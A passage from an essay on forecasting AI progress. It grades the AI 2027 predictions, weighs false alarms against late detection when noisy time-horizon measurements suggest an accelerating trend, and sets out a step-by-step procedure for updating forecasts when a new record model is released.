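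In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace predicted in the "AI 2027" scenario, which they later revised to about 75%. A forecaster who had adopted the scenario's pace would have needed to predict slower progress, even while superforecasters needed to predict faster progress. The right correction therefore depends on a forecaster's own record, and a general rule that people underestimate AI isn't enough.

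In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better than an algorithm that extended the current trend. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was no evidence that the median beat the algorithm either. The comparison favours the algorithm somewhat, since many of the questions concerned things that change slowly. The result is still a good reason to start from the trend and to require evidence before departing from it in either direction.

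### False alarms and late detection

A strict rule for declaring that a trend has changed produces few false alarms but detects real changes later. To estimate this delay for time horizons, suppose the doubling time falls from seven months to four and a new record model appears every two months. Suppose also that each reading has an independent error of up to a factor of 2.2 either way, at the 95% level. METR describes an error of about a factor of two as typical before its suite ran short of hard tasks.

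After each reading, the forecaster multiplies the running odds by how many times more likely that reading is under the faster trend than under the old one, and declares a change once the odds reach a threshold. If the trend has not changed, the chance that the odds ever reach 20 to 1 is at most one in 20, however often the forecaster checks.

| Odds required | Highest chance of a false alarm | Typical delay | How far the old trend is too low by then |
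|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 33% | 8 months | 1.8-fold |
| 20 to 1 | 5% | 10 months | 2.1-fold |
| 100 to 1 | 1% | 12 months | 2.4-fold |

Most of the delay comes before the odds reach 3 to 1, the most lenient threshold. Requiring 20 to 1 instead adds only two months, because the two trends are by then diverging quickly. With readings as noisy as the one for Opus 4.6, the delays grow to about 10, 14 and 16 months. These figures are optimistic because the calculation assumes that the forecaster knows the starting level and the date of the possible change.

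The case for caution is that the newest measurements are the least reliable, as METR's correction for Opus 4.6 and the weaker scores of the released o3 showed. If a forecaster reacts fully to each model, the estimate will also swing back and forth, as Greenblatt's did when it went from 25% to 15% and then to nearly 30% in less than a year. Readers can't plan around a number that keeps reversing, and a forecaster whose estimate does so regularly is giving each new result too much weight.

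But in AI, caution has probably led to larger errors than overreaction over the past few years. Tournament forecasts were often far too low, and the faster growth that some people took for a bump in 2025 continued. Delay also causes large errors when a quantity doubles within months. Climate scientists needed about a decade to detect faster warming, but the extra warming in that time was only about 0.2°C. If time horizons double every four months instead of seven, a forecaster who keeps to the old trend for a decade will be too low by a factor of more than 7,000.

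A forecaster can avoid much of this trade-off by changing the probabilities a little after every reading, without waiting to declare a break. The forecaster then needs the strict threshold only to announce that the trend has changed. The harm each error would do should affect what people decide to do. If missing a real acceleration would do four times as much harm as preparing for one that never comes, it is worth preparing once the probability exceeds 20%. This does not make the acceleration any more likely, and a forecaster who raises the probability to be safe will mislead everyone who would be harmed differently by the two errors.

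### A procedure for the day of a record

1. Write down the expected value before the result is known, with a range and a probability for each plausible trend. Cotra's January forecast implied 6.8 hours for a model released in early February, which makes the size of the surprise easy to calculate. Without such a figure, GPT-5 would have looked like good news for fast progress simply because it was a record.

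2. Adjust for the test conditions, such as the computing budget, and look for any later corrections. Someone who used METR's first figure for Opus 4.6 would have started every later projection 21% too high.

3. Check other benchmarks. When METR published its reading for Opus 4.5, an online commenter compared it with what the progress of a related model would have predicted. The 50% time horizon was about 4.5 months ahead of schedule, but the Epoch Capabilities Index was only 1.3 months ahead, a coding benchmark was about on schedule, and the 80% time horizon was a month behind. The commenter concluded that the true horizon was probably a little over three hours, not nearly five. Opus 4.6 later scored far above both figures, so this discount may have been too large, but unusual tasks in the shared suite could have lifted both models.

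4. Update the level and the slope separately. The level should move by the share of the surprise that is probably real, and the whole forecast moves with it. The slope should move only as far as the odds between the competing trends justify, which for Opus 4.6 was from 50% to 56%. Any further change, such as Kokotajlo's lower requirement for automated coding, needs its own reason.

5. Name the next result that would decide between the trends, and check that the test can measure it. In February 2026, another reading on METR's suite could not have done this. From 12 hours, either trend would have passed 16 hours within three months, and METR considers readings above that level unreliable. The Epoch Capabilities Index was a better choice. The top score was 154 in January and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so a score well above 162 by midsummer would have pointed to faster growth. For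 the trend that METR reported in November 2026, the test is a later model on the same new suite. A doubling time of 3.6 months and a return to seven months would lead to horizons that differ by a factor of two by July 2027.
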